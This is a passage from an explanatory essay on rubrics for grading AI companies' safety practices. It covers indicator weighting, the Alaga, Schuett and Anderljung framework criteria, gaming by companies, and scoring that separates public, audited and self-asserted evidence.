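Once outcomes are known, builders can give more weight to the indicators that predicted them. But with 37 indicators and only nine companies, some set of weights would fit almost any record of outcomes, even a random one. It is safer to adjust the weights of a few broad groups of indicators and then check the new weights against later outcomes.

Revising a rubric also makes it harder to compare one year's results with the next. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that readers can follow each company's progress. A publisher that changes its weights could score one edition with both the old and new weights, to show which companies moved because of the change. Announcing changes early gives organisations time to respond. For example, Euro NCAP requires 60% on safe driving for five stars in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 80% after that.

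### A rubric for safety frameworks

In 2024, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a rubric for grading AI developers' safety frameworks. The rubric already separates some of these matters. It has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators, and graders mark each criterion from A (gold standard) to F (substandard).

| Criterion | What graders judge | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Whether the framework would plausibly keep risks acceptable if the company followed it | Effect |
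| Robustness | Whether it would still work if circumstances changed or a safeguard failed | Effect |
| Feasibility | Whether the company can realistically do what it promises | Compliance |
| Compliance | Whether responsibilities, incentives and monitoring make staff likely to follow it | Compliance |
| Empowerment | Whether the people who carry it out have enough resources and independence | Compliance |
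| Transparency | Whether the commitments and the reasons for them are clear and complete | Disclosure |
| External scrutiny | Whether outside experts review the framework and check that the company follows it | Disclosure, and partly compliance |

Five of the seven criteria therefore concern effect or compliance, which is a much better balance than in a rubric that mostly counts published policies. Feasibility would fail the indicator test, since a richer and more skilled company can keep more difficult promises. It still belongs in the rubric, because a promise doesn't protect anyone if the company can't keep it. But a high grade on feasibility should not make up for a low grade on credibility. Averaging the grades could also give a middling grade to a very clear framework that wouldn't work.

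The proposal includes three ways of grading: surveys, audits and Delphi studies. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their grades. The choice of method matters because experts who have only the published framework must judge even compliance from what the company has disclosed, while an auditor can look at records and interview staff.

Stelling and colleagues also point out that broad criteria such as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Their own 65 criteria are more specific, but a company can meet many of them by adding a paragraph to its framework. Graders using the broader rubric can more freely mark down a paragraph that would make no difference in practice, but they also disagree with each other more.

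### Gaming

Organisations will try to raise their scores without becoming safer, and the repairs above give them new ways to do it. A developer could blame a safety test for a delay it had already planned. A bank could give an officer the authority to stop releases but never tell the officer when one is due. If requirements rise with capability, companies also have a reason to understate what their models can do. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation.

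Car makers have similar incentives, and Euro NCAP's rules limit them. Safety equipment normally counts towards a car's basic rating only if it is standard on that model throughout the area the programme covers, so a manufacturer can't win points with a specially equipped test car. Test drivers also watch for systems that intervene so aggressively, or raise so many false alarms, that drivers won't accept them. In extreme cases, the programme can withhold the rating. An AI rubric could likewise withhold a grade from a company that gave assessors a different model from the one its customers get.

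Assessors can detect some gaming by keeping part of the test secret. Suppose they publish eight kinds of emergency drill and keep two others secret. If a company's success rate rises from 60% to 90% on the published drills but only from 60% to 65% on the secret ones, most of the improvement came from preparing for the test. But a company can't learn from a requirement it has never seen, and it may reasonably complain about losing marks for not meeting one.

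The risk of gaming is a weak argument for keeping the easier indicators, because a rich company can meet an indicator like "employs AI specialists" without cheating, by hiring them.

### Evidence that outsiders can't check

Stricter indicators also make a rubric more dependent on private evidence. Anyone can read a published policy, but drill results and cancelled releases are usually confidential. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

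A rubric can show how much of a score depends on trust. Suppose a company is marked out of 10 on ten equally weighted indicators. Public evidence supports a mark of 7 on six of them, an independent auditor has seen evidence for a mark of 8 on two, and the company merely asserts that it deserves 9 on the last two. Its score is 4.2 on public evidence alone, 5.8 with the auditor's evidence and 7.6 with the company's assertions included. A buyer could use the 5.8 and ask the company about the last two indicators.

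Reporting the scores this way puts pressure on companies to let auditors in, but it can penalise companies that have good reasons for secrecy. For example, a detailed account of how a monitor works could help an attacker avoid it. An assessor could publish the monitor's detection and false alarm rates without describing how it works.
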